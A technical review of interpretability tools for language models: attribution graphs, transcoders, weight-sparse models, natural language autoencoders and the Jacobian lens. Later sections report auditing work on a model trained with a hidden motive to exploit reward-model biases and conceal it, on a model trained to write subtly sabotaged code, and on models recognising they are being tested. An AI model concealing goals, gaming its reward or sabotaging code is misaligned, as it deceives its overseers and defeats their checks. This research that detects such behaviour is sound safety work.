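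The public tool supports only GPT-2 models, but OpenAI kept using attribution separately from the tool. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), who had both worked on Transformer Debugger, used attribution to study the mechanisms behind misaligned answers.

### Transcoders and replacement models

Slopes are unreliable in a transformer largely because of the MLP layers. An MLP is nonlinear, so the effect of an SAE feature before the MLP on one after it depends on everything else that enters the layer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), the Anthropic paper behind circuit-tracer, avoids this problem by replacing the MLP with a simpler component.

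That component is a transcoder. Like an SAE, it has an encoder and a decoder, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input rather than to copy the input. Each feature reads from the residual stream through its encoder vector and writes to it through its decoder vector. With no MLP between two features, the influence of the first on the second is the first feature's strength times the overlap between its decoder vector and the second feature's encoder vector.

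A per-layer transcoder covers one MLP. Models often repeat themselves, however, and strengthen the same concept layer after layer. Given the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", a graph made with per-layer transcoders contained a path of seven steps in which every step was a feature for Copenhagen. A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature write to its own layer's MLP output and to those of all later layers, so the copy **m̂** of the output at layer ℓ draws on the feature strengths **f** from every layer up to ℓ:

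$$\hat{\mathbf{m}}_{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\,\mathbf{f}_k + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}$$

The seven steps then collapsed into features at layer 1. This makes the graph much easier to read, but it may misrepresent how the model works. In the per-layer version, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups went on reinforcing each other. The cross-layer version does not show this interaction, so its graph is wrong about the mechanism if the model does work that way.

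Cross-layer transcoders also take a lot of computing power and storage to train because they have decoders for every pair of layers. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. It has about 20 billion weights, compared with 1.2 billion in the model itself. Training took 17 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors, and the saved activations would have filled about 20 terabytes without compression. Draye and colleagues wrote their own software because Anthropic had not released its training framework, though Ameisen and colleagues had published guidance on building one.

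A replacement model substitutes transcoders for the MLPs in every layer and keeps the original attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues built one for a small 18-layer model, using a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features. It predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy prompts, they tested only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement that differs from the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer.

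They therefore built a separate local replacement model for each prompt, with two changes. First, they measured the difference between each MLP's output on the prompt and the transcoder's copy, and added it back as a fixed error term. Second, they froze both the attention patterns (how much each token draws from each earlier one) and the factors by which the model rescales the residual stream. The local model's output on that prompt exactly matches the original's, but these changes guarantee the match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

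### Attribution graphs, worked through one prompt

Once attention and rescaling are fixed, every connection between features is linear, and one can calculate its size exactly. An attribution graph has a node for each active feature, each input token, each error term and each likely next token. The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where *a* is the source's activation and *w* is the virtual weight. The virtual weight adds up all the linear routes from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, whether they run straight along the residual stream or through attention heads that carry information from one token to another. The edges into a feature add up to its input, and the feature is active if this total exceeds its threshold.

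A common example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which requires two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The table shows a much simplified graph with invented numbers. The features for the words "Dallas", "state" and "capital" have activations of 4, 2 and 5.

| From | To | Activation × virtual weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "Texas" | 4 × 0.9 | 3.6 |
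| "state" | "Texas" | 2 × 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Error term | "Texas" | | 1.0 |
| "capital" | "say a capital" | 5 × 0.6 | 3.0 |
| "state" | "say a capital" | 2 × 0.5 | 1.0 |
| "Texas" | "say Austin" | 5 × 0.6 | 3.0 |
| "say a capital" | "say Austin" | 4 × 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Dallas" | "say Austin" | 4 × 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Error term | "say Austin" | | 0.6 |
| "say Austin" | Logit for Austin | 6 × 0.8 | 4.8 |
| "Texas" | Logit for Austin | 5 × 0.24 | 1.2 |

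The edges into "Texas" add up to 5.0, which is then used as its activation in the edges further down. "Say Austin" receives 6.0, half of it from "Texas". The direct edge from "Dallas" is a shortcut, a sign that the model may also have memorised that Dallas and Austin go together. The shortcut is weak in this example, so most of the answer passes through the intermediate step.

Real graphs can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total entering the same node, which gives each source's share of that node's input. With these shares in a matrix **N**, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

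$$\mathbf{B} = \mathbf{N} + \mathbf{N}^2 + \mathbf{N}^3 + \dots = (\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{N})^{-1} - \mathbf{I}$$

In the example, "Texas" supplies 20% of the Austin logit directly. It also supplies half of "say Austin", which supplies the other 80%, so the total influence of "Texas" is 20% + 40% = 60%. The two error terms together account for 20%, which would be a good result. In two graphs that Ameisen and colleagues made for the same prompt, the share traceable to the input tokens was 61% with a cross-layer transcoder and 37% with per-layer transcoders.

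Pruning removes the nodes and edges with the least influence. For one prompt about an acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that features and tokens accounted for all the inputs to the important nodes. The default left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70. The user then groups similar nodes into supernodes. For example, three features may respond to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts, but they belong together if the model is forming an acronym, because only the initial D matters. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all the cases they needed, so the grouping depends on the user's judgement.

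This produces a hypothesis, which researchers can test by changing the features in the original model. Suppose "say Austin" has a threshold of 4.5. Removing "Texas" would lower its input from 6.0 to 3.0, and removing "say a capital" would lower it to 4.0, so either change would switch it off. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) reports this kind of experiment on the real graph for Gemma 2 2B. Suppressing the features for "capital" made the model answer "Texas". Suppressing the features for Texas made it answer "Albany", which is still a state capital, but of New York. Adding a feature for California produced "Sacramento". Lin considered the results pretty strong evidence for the circuit but not proof, which seems right. They show that the intermediate step affects the answer, and they would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised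 a link from Dallas to Austin.

Arithmetic was a more demanding test for Ameisen and colleagues, because they could work out exactly which sums activate each feature. For 36 + 59, their graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, had one path that estimated the rough size of the answer and another that worked out its last digit from the pair 6 and 9. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as the two paths would suggest. They warned against reading much into patterns in the wrong answers. The 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9, but when they suppressed the 9 instead, the model answered 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would give.

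These tests are coarser than the graphs because Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole supernodes, setting each feature to the negative of its original value. They also held the attention patterns fixed and chose the range of layers where the change had the largest effect, a choice that favours the hypothesis. In a broader check, they compared the influence of one feature on another with the effect of ablating the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over subsequent layers, so a single link in a graph deserves more trust than a long chain of links.

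### The circuit-tracer library

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library that lets outsiders run this method. The user names a model and a set of transcoders and supplies one prompt, whereas earlier open-source software also needed a dataset and a measure of performance. By default, the library traces the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer make up 95% of the probability. It can also trace the difference between two tokens, the task Transformer Debugger was built for. To change a feature, the user specifies its layer, number, token position and new value, and the library returns the model's new output and the new activations of all the other features.

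Memory was the main engineering problem, since the transcoders are often much larger than the model. The library keeps their decoder weights on disk and loads them only as needed, so it uses about as much memory as the model alone. Hanna and colleagues could therefore trace circuits in models of up to 14 billion parameters on a single processor, up from 2 billion in earlier open-source work. Gemma 2 2B fits on the free processors in Google's Colab service.

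The choice of models depends on who has trained transcoders for them. PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, the page for a version that an outside developer packaged, lists the following sets:

| Model | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | From Gemma Scope | 426,000 or 2.5 million features |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | 524,000 features |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B | None listed |
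| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B, base and chat | None listed |
| GPT-OSS 20B (OpenAI's open-weight model) | None listed | Yes |

Gemma 3 needs an alternative way of running the model that is still experimental, runs more slowly and uses more memory. The library uses existing transcoders and does not train new ones. Part of the list came from a joint study by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia. The study's authors included Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. Lin writes that four of the teams split the work of building and comparing eleven transcoder designs, and that the study's public results included cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

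About two weeks after the release, users had generated almost 5,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, and the site had to change how it labels features. Many features in these graphs matter for the token they promote rather than the text that activates them, but the older labelling method mostly considered the activating text. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a feature that the older method labelled "citation numbers". The new method also showed the labelling model the tokens that came next, which were all the number 8, and the label became "say 8". A user who trusted the old label would have misread any graph that contained the feature, even if every edge was correct.

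### What the graphs leave out

Anthropic's announcement of the library said that attribution graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps. The original method's largest gap is in explaining attention. The method freezes the attention patterns, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. According to the graph, the model answered "B" because of a feature that is active after the letter B. The graph did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct, because that knowledge had acted through attention. They called the graphs "essentially useless" for prompts of this kind. By hand, they found three features that seemed to mark the correct option and showed that these were crucial to the answer.

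Outside researchers have since filled part of this gap. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues announced that Neuronpedia could draw graphs using a method from the research group OpenMOSS. The method replaces both the attention layers and the MLPs with sparse, interpretable components. For each attention component, the graph lists the pairs of features that caused the model to attend from one token to another, with one feature of each pair at each token. So far the site offers this for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Tracing pairs is a much larger problem, since a thousand features at each token give a million possible pairs. Draye and colleagues' library, also from 2026, still freezes attention.

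The error terms are another gap, and they can be worst on the prompts that safety researchers most need to explain. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing malware, written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, and the model refused. The researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. They thought the transcoder did badly because the text was so unlike ordinary prompts. Attempts to get around a model's safety training are often unusual in the same way.

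A graph also shows only active features, while a model's answer can depend on an inactive one. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress a group of features that stand for "can't answer". Explaining why the model invented an answer about somebody would require knowing why the "can't answer" features were off, but the graph omits inactive features by default. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about the fictitious Michael Batkin. This method works when the researcher already suspects what to compare.

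Finally, each graph covers one prompt. It may be tempting to generalise from it, but features are often narrower than they look. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. One might hope to avoid the problem by studying the virtual weights along the residual stream, which are the same for every prompt. But with millions of features sharing one stream, many pairs have large weights between them by accident and are never active together. The paper's remedy is to rescale each weight *V* from feature *i* to feature *j* by how strongly the two are active together on real text:

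$$V'_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

This removes many meaningless connections. It also tends to hide cases where one feature suppresses another, because such pairs are rarely active together, and it can make a very small weight look important. Ameisen and colleagues found the connections across all prompts mostly hard to understand, although most of those among features involved in two-digit addition made sense.

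### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI doubted that a better substitute for the MLPs could fully solve these problems. A circuit made of transcoder features may reflect the transcoder as much as the model. They instead trained models, with an architecture close to GPT-2's, whose own neurons and weights are simple enough to understand. They started with a normal dense model and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. A neuron left with only a few connections cannot easily take part in many unrelated computations.

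To find circuits in weight-sparse models, OpenAI researchers wrote 20 simple Python code-completion tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes with which the model could still do it when every other node was fixed at its average activation. Each node is a single neuron or one channel of an attention layer or the residual stream, and each edge is one nonzero weight. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well.

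The clearest circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, determines whether a string of text should end in a single or a double quotation mark. It uses attention, in which a head computes a query for the current token and a key for each earlier token, attends where query and key match, and copies a value from there.

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. A second is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
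2. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the final token attends to the opening mark and ignores the text in between.
3. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value, and copies it to the final token. A positive value leads the model to close with a double mark and a negative one with a single mark.

This explanation includes attention and applies to the whole task, not just one prompt. It has also passed a stricter test than most attribution graphs have. The circuit performs the task almost perfectly when the rest of the model is fixed at its average activations, and the model fails when only the circuit is removed. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between its four main components and the network, so those components may have other uses.

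Predicting something new is an even better test of an explanation. One of the sparse models has to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. Gao and colleagues found that it detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and writes two brackets if the average is high enough. If so, a long list should dilute the average and cause a mistake, and it did, in both the circuit and the complete model. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers had therefore found a weakness in dense models by studying a sparse one, which they hope to do at larger scale.

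In an informal account of their work on weight-sparse models, Gao and colleagues say they aim to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, which might reveal patterns to look for in stronger systems. They are far from that scale. They interpreted only three of the 20 tasks by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Their explanation of the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, is only partial. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability, because current hardware handles scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier.

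The researchers also tried to connect sparse models to ordinary (dense) ones with bridges, small trained maps that translate activations from one model to the other at each layer. In a sparse model bridged to a four-layer dense model, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark into the signal for a single one. When they carried this change over the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These two experiments on a tiny model are little evidence of whether bridges would work for large models. If they did, researchers could train a sparse partner for just one kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, and save most of the compute.

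All the sparse models in the paper are public. OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* is a ready-to-run copy of the one that counts brackets and tracks variables. It has 0.4 billion parameters, including those set to zero, and an Apache 2.0 licence. Neuronpedia added a viewer for the model in April 2026, but it covers only the MLP layers, and Lin and colleagues warn that the work behind it still needs full validation. The release supports only OpenAI's own models. A researcher studying Gemma or Qwen can start using circuit-tracer the same day, but would have to train a sparse model or a bridge before using this approach.

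## Tools that turn internal activations into words

With SAEs and attribution graphs, someone still has to work out what each feature means. OpenAI automated that step for neurons in its 2023 release. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activation on every token and wrote a short explanation of the neuron. Then, given only that explanation and a passage of text, it predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The explanation scored well if the predictions rose and fell with the real activations. Many feature labels still come from similar methods. Lin and Chanin point out that writing explanations with a frontier model can be expensive, that scoring them costs even more, and that the results depend on the prompt's wording and the examples shown.

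A label of this kind describes one neuron or feature across many passages. Anthropic's two tools from 2026 instead put into words the contents of a single activation, from one token of one text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a few short paragraphs, and the Jacobian lens (J-lens) gives a ranked list of single tokens.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works like a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but with English text in place of the list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds an NLA from two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into an explanation. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the explanation alone. If it succeeds, the explanation must contain much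 of the activation's information.

The verbalizer is a language model, so its input is normally tokens. To give it an activation, the researchers write a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token. A model normally converts each token into a list of numbers before its first layer. The researchers replace the placeholder's numbers with the rescaled activation, and the verbalizer then generates an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor is a copy of the model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It processes the explanation, and a small learned map converts its activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

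Plain copies of the model perform badly at first. The verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a token. For a warm-up, the researchers cut passages off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model would have to be "thinking about" at each cut. The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the descriptions.

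Reinforcement learning then takes over, and Claude's descriptions are no longer needed. Each training step works as follows:

1. The verbalizer writes several different explanations *z* of the same activation **h**.
2. The reconstructor (AR, for activation reconstructor) turns each explanation into a copy of the activation, and the explanation earns a reward that is higher the closer the copy is:

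$$r(\mathbf{h}, z) = -\,\|\mathbf{h} - \text{AR}(z)\|^2$$

3. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations like those that beat the group's average.
4. Ordinary supervised training moves the reconstructor's copies closer to **h**.

Suppose activations have two numbers and **h** is (0.6, 0.8). The reconstructor produces (0.5, 0.8) from "a rhyme about a rabbit" and (0.9, 0.3) from "a recipe for carrots". The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.34, so training makes the verbalizer more likely to mention the rhyme, without any label identifying the text as a poem.

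The researchers measure progress by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is one minus the unexplained fraction used for SAEs. The warm-up typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs in the paper reach 0.6 to 0.8.

The reward does not require the explanations to be true, or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, and in early experiments without the warm-up, some runs drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The warm-up and a penalty for straying too far from it keep the text in ordinary English. To look for a subtler code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the text's meaning rather than its exact wording. The verbalizer could also score well by copying the original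 passage. It sometimes quotes whole sentences, but it could not copy everything because the training passages were longer than the explanations could be.

### How well NLAs did in Anthropic's tests

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues devised five tests for which they knew in advance what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation reveals it. They ran these tests on NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and scores generally rose during training. Some gains were small. The Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86% on a classification test, so nearly all of its ability was there before reinforcement learning began. The researchers acknowledge that a language model reading only the original text would probably do well on all five tests. The scores are therefore useful for comparing NLAs, but they don't show that an NLA finds anything a careful reader of the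 text would miss.

Editing an explanation is a better test of whether it describes something the model uses. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completes the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit", and the explanation of its activation at the line break already mentions a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to that activation. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

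Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the change might just have made Claude more likely to say "mouse". A second experiment avoids that problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations made odd answers much more common, although the edit did not favour any particular number. However, Claude's tendency to give even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

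Safety researchers most want to use NLAs to learn what a model represents but does not write, such as that it is probably being tested. There is no direct way to check such a reading, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the readings changed when they should. They read the NLA explanations for 50 random tokens of each Opus 4.6 response and flagged the response if any explanation referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. They also flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. Rewriting the test prompts to look more realistic lowered the share of flagged responses or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations they tried, though several differences were within the noise.

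On an evaluation that tempts the model into blackmail, the NLA was worse than reading the response at detecting that the model suspected a test. The model sometimes wrote that it suspected one, but the 50 tokens usually did not include that passage, and the explanations for neighbouring tokens did not mention the suspicion. The flag rates can therefore be used to compare conditions, but not to estimate how often a model recognises a test.

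The paper's most demanding test was an auditing game whose target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive, which Anthropic had planted in two stages. Anthropic first trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models (the models that grade answers during training). It then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then questioned the model, examined its activations and wrote a report. To win, the agent had to go beyond listing the model's odd habits and establish that they exploited what the model had learned about reward models.

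Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAEs led the agents to features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not to the idea that connected them. NLAs revealed that idea, though they did not significantly increase the number of habits the agents found. When agents could search the documents from the first stage, a search for "reward model" turned up the invented study almost immediately, and having an NLA gave no further benefit.

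This is a clear improvement, but agents with an NLA and no training data still failed in at least 85% of runs. The researchers also trained the NLA on generic text starting from a copy of the misaligned model, whose weights already contained the invented study. An explanation that names the study may therefore come partly from the verbalizer's own weights rather than the activation. This may not matter to an auditor, who finds the problem either way, but it makes the game weaker evidence that NLAs read activations faithfully.

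### The NLAs that outsiders can use

Anthropic's trained pairs are on Hugging Face in the collection *NLA Models* (kitft, 2026). Each pair works on activations from one layer, about two-thirds of the way through its model.

| Model studied | Layer | Verbalizer (parameters) | Reconstructor (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20 | 8 billion | 5 billion |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32 | 12 billion | 8 billion |
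| Gemma 3 27B | 41 | 27 billion | 19 billion |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 71 billion | 47 billion |

Having an NLA for only one layer limits what users can find. In the auditing game, the successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but never the general idea of reward-model bias. Someone using only the released layer of an open model could miss a problem in the same way.

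The card for the smallest verbalizer, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* (kitft, 2026), gives an FVE of 0.752. That figure is for the kinds of text used in training, half chat conversations and half web pages, so it doesn't measure how well the NLA works on unusual prompts such as attempts to get around a model's safety training. The model has an Apache 2.0 licence.

The training code is public, so anyone can train a new pair for another model or layer. ceselder released one for a newer Qwen model, *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, trained with a library called easyNLA. Its FVE rose from 53% to about 78% over 800 steps of reinforcement learning. The method might have reached outsiders without Anthropic, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that another researcher, Chalnev, independently developed a very similar pair of models at about the same time. An outsider would have been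 less likely to pay to train a pair for a 70-billion-parameter model and then give it away.

The verbalizers may also help with the older task of labelling features. Lin and Chanin fed the directions of SAE features into Gemma's verbalizer and got passable labels for some of them. They called the trial "super unscientific" and did not know why it worked. They also tried the reverse, giving existing labels to the reconstructor, but the vectors it produced almost never resembled the features.

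### How the Jacobian lens works

The J-lens needs no second language model. It improves on the logit lens, an older technique that treats an intermediate activation as if it were the final one. At the end of a language model, a matrix called the unembedding, **W**ᵤ, converts the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the activation **h**ₗ at an earlier layer *l*:

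$$\text{logit lens}(\mathbf{h}_l) = \text{softmax}\big(\mathbf{W}_U\,\text{norm}(\mathbf{h}_l)\big)$$

The norm is the model's usual rescaling before the unembedding, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. This method works if layer *l* represents concepts in the same directions as the last layer. That assumption is reasonable near the end of the model, but earlier layers use different directions, so the results are often gibberish.

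Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this by measuring what the remaining layers do to an activation on average. They change the activation at token *t* very slightly and calculate how each number in the final residual stream responds, both at that token and at every later token *t′*. The resulting table of slopes is called a Jacobian. They average it over all these pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts, and insert the average before the unembedding:

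$$\mathbf{J}_l = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{l,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{J-lens}(\mathbf{h}_l) = \text{softmax}\big(\mathbf{W}_U\,\text{norm}(\mathbf{J}_l\mathbf{h}_l)\big)$$

The slopes are averaged over many unrelated prompts because the slopes for one prompt depend partly on how that prompt uses a concept. These effects tend to cancel in the average, leaving the concept's general tendency to make the model output a certain word, immediately or later.

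For a small example, suppose the residual stream has two numbers and the vocabulary has two words. The final score for "spider" is the first number, and the score for "been" is the second. Two prompts give these Jacobians and this average:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 1.0 \\ 0.6 & 0.0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.0 & 0.8 \\ -0.4 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \mathbf{J} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.9 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

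In both prompts, raising the second intermediate number strongly raises the final score for "spider" (by 1.0 and 0.8), so the average effect is still large, at 0.9. The first number's effect on "been" is positive in one prompt and negative in the other (0.6 and −0.4), so it averages only 0.1. Suppose an intermediate activation is (1, 2). The logit lens reads it directly and ranks "been" first, with a score of 2 against 1 for "spider". The J-lens multiplies it by **J**, gets (1.9, 0.3), and ranks "spider" first. This example omits the rescaling step, which would not change the order.

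*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on Hugging Face, shows the same difference in a real model, the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the logit lens gave possible next words such as "been" and "not", and "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24, before "legs" and "claws" overtook it. The word is in neither the prompt nor the expected answer, but belongs to the intermediate step of identifying the animal.

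### How well the lens did in Anthropic's tests

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six kinds of prompt with a known intermediate step, checking how high each lens ranked the word for that step. The J-lens beat the logit lens on all six, though only modestly on two. It also beat the tuned lens, another refinement of the logit lens, which learns a map for each layer that best predicts the model's final output. The tuned lens tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate step. The J-lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next word, but this isn't a drawback when the goal is to see how the model reached its answer.

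A high rank does not prove that the model uses the concept, so the researchers also edited the activations. Each token has its own direction at each layer, and the researchers swapped the amounts of two tokens' directions in an activation, leaving the rest unchanged. When Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that required a similar unstated intermediate step, the swap produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

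The results were weaker when the researchers tested whether the model uses one direction for many purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" correctly changed Claude's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It failed mostly where the original concept had barely shown up in the lens, and it worked especially poorly for number words. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

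The lens also passed a simple test in which Anthropic applied it to a model that colleagues had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. The readings at the start of the model's replies to ordinary coding requests included "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud". The unmodified model's readings contained no similar words.

Anthropic released the code, the demo, and the prompts from its experiments. The paper also includes pseudocode, which would help anyone rebuilding the lens without the code.

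### What each tool costs and what the reader gets

The lens takes far less computation. For Gemma 2 2B, the lens matrix for one layer has about 5.3 million entries, compared with 75 million weights in a narrow SAE. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, a lens fitted on only 10 prompts beat both older lenses. *jspace-lenses* (2026) describes a lens that an outsider fitted overnight for a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using an Apple laptop and 40 prompts that took about nine minutes each. For an NLA on Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. The Gemma model is about 20 times larger than the DeepSeek model, so the two times are not directly comparable, but training an NLA of that size on a laptop is unlikely to be practical.

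| | Natural language autoencoder | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Warm-up and reinforcement learning on two copies of the model | Averaging slopes over 10 to 1,000 prompts |
| Layers covered | One per trained pair | All, but readings from the first third are mostly noise |
| Work to read one activation | Writing about 500 tokens | One matrix multiplication, then the unembedding |
| Output | A few short paragraphs | A ranked list of tokens |
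| Typical fault | A fluent statement that is false | A fragment of a word, or a missing concept |

The compute each tool needs determines how people can use it. An NLA would write about 5 million tokens to cover a 10,000-token transcript, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider a full reading impractical at around that transcript length. Users have to choose which tokens to read, and the blackmail evaluation showed how easily a sample can miss the important ones. The J-lens uses so little compute that people can run it on every token and use it to flag transcripts for closer study.

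An NLA takes more resources than the lens, but it can express a plan or a suspicion in a sentence, while the lens gives only the words "fake" and "fictional". An NLA also doesn't need a question. Other researchers have trained activation oracles, models that answer questions about an activation, but a question can suggest its own answer. If someone asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, an oracle can guess "yes". An NLA's unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence that the model represents the user that way.

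### How the words can mislead

NLA explanations often contain false statements, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulations. One explanation of the rabbit couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The general theme is right more often than the names and quotations, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true.

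The reconstructor is only a weak check on whether the claims in an explanation are true. On average, deleting a true claim harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results for individual claims are too noisy to rely on. The rate of false claims also stayed about the same throughout training while the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose, so a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that any given claim is true.

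These findings all concern claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. Users care more about claims such as "the model is planning to mislead the grader", and nobody has measured how often those are false. Because the verbalizer is a capable language model, it could infer a plausible motive that the activation does not contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a hypothesis and testing it by another method.

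The J-lens outputs lists of tokens, so it cannot make up a sentence, but the lists are easy to over-interpret. It has directions only for single tokens, so "blackmail" can show up as "black", and the reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues partly solved this with a variant, the template lens, which covers about 12,700 common words of any length. The template lens needs a few hundred runs of the model for each word, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer instead of the intermediate steps. A list also does not show how its words relate. If "user" and "deceive" both rank highly, the model may represent the user as the deceiver or as the victim.

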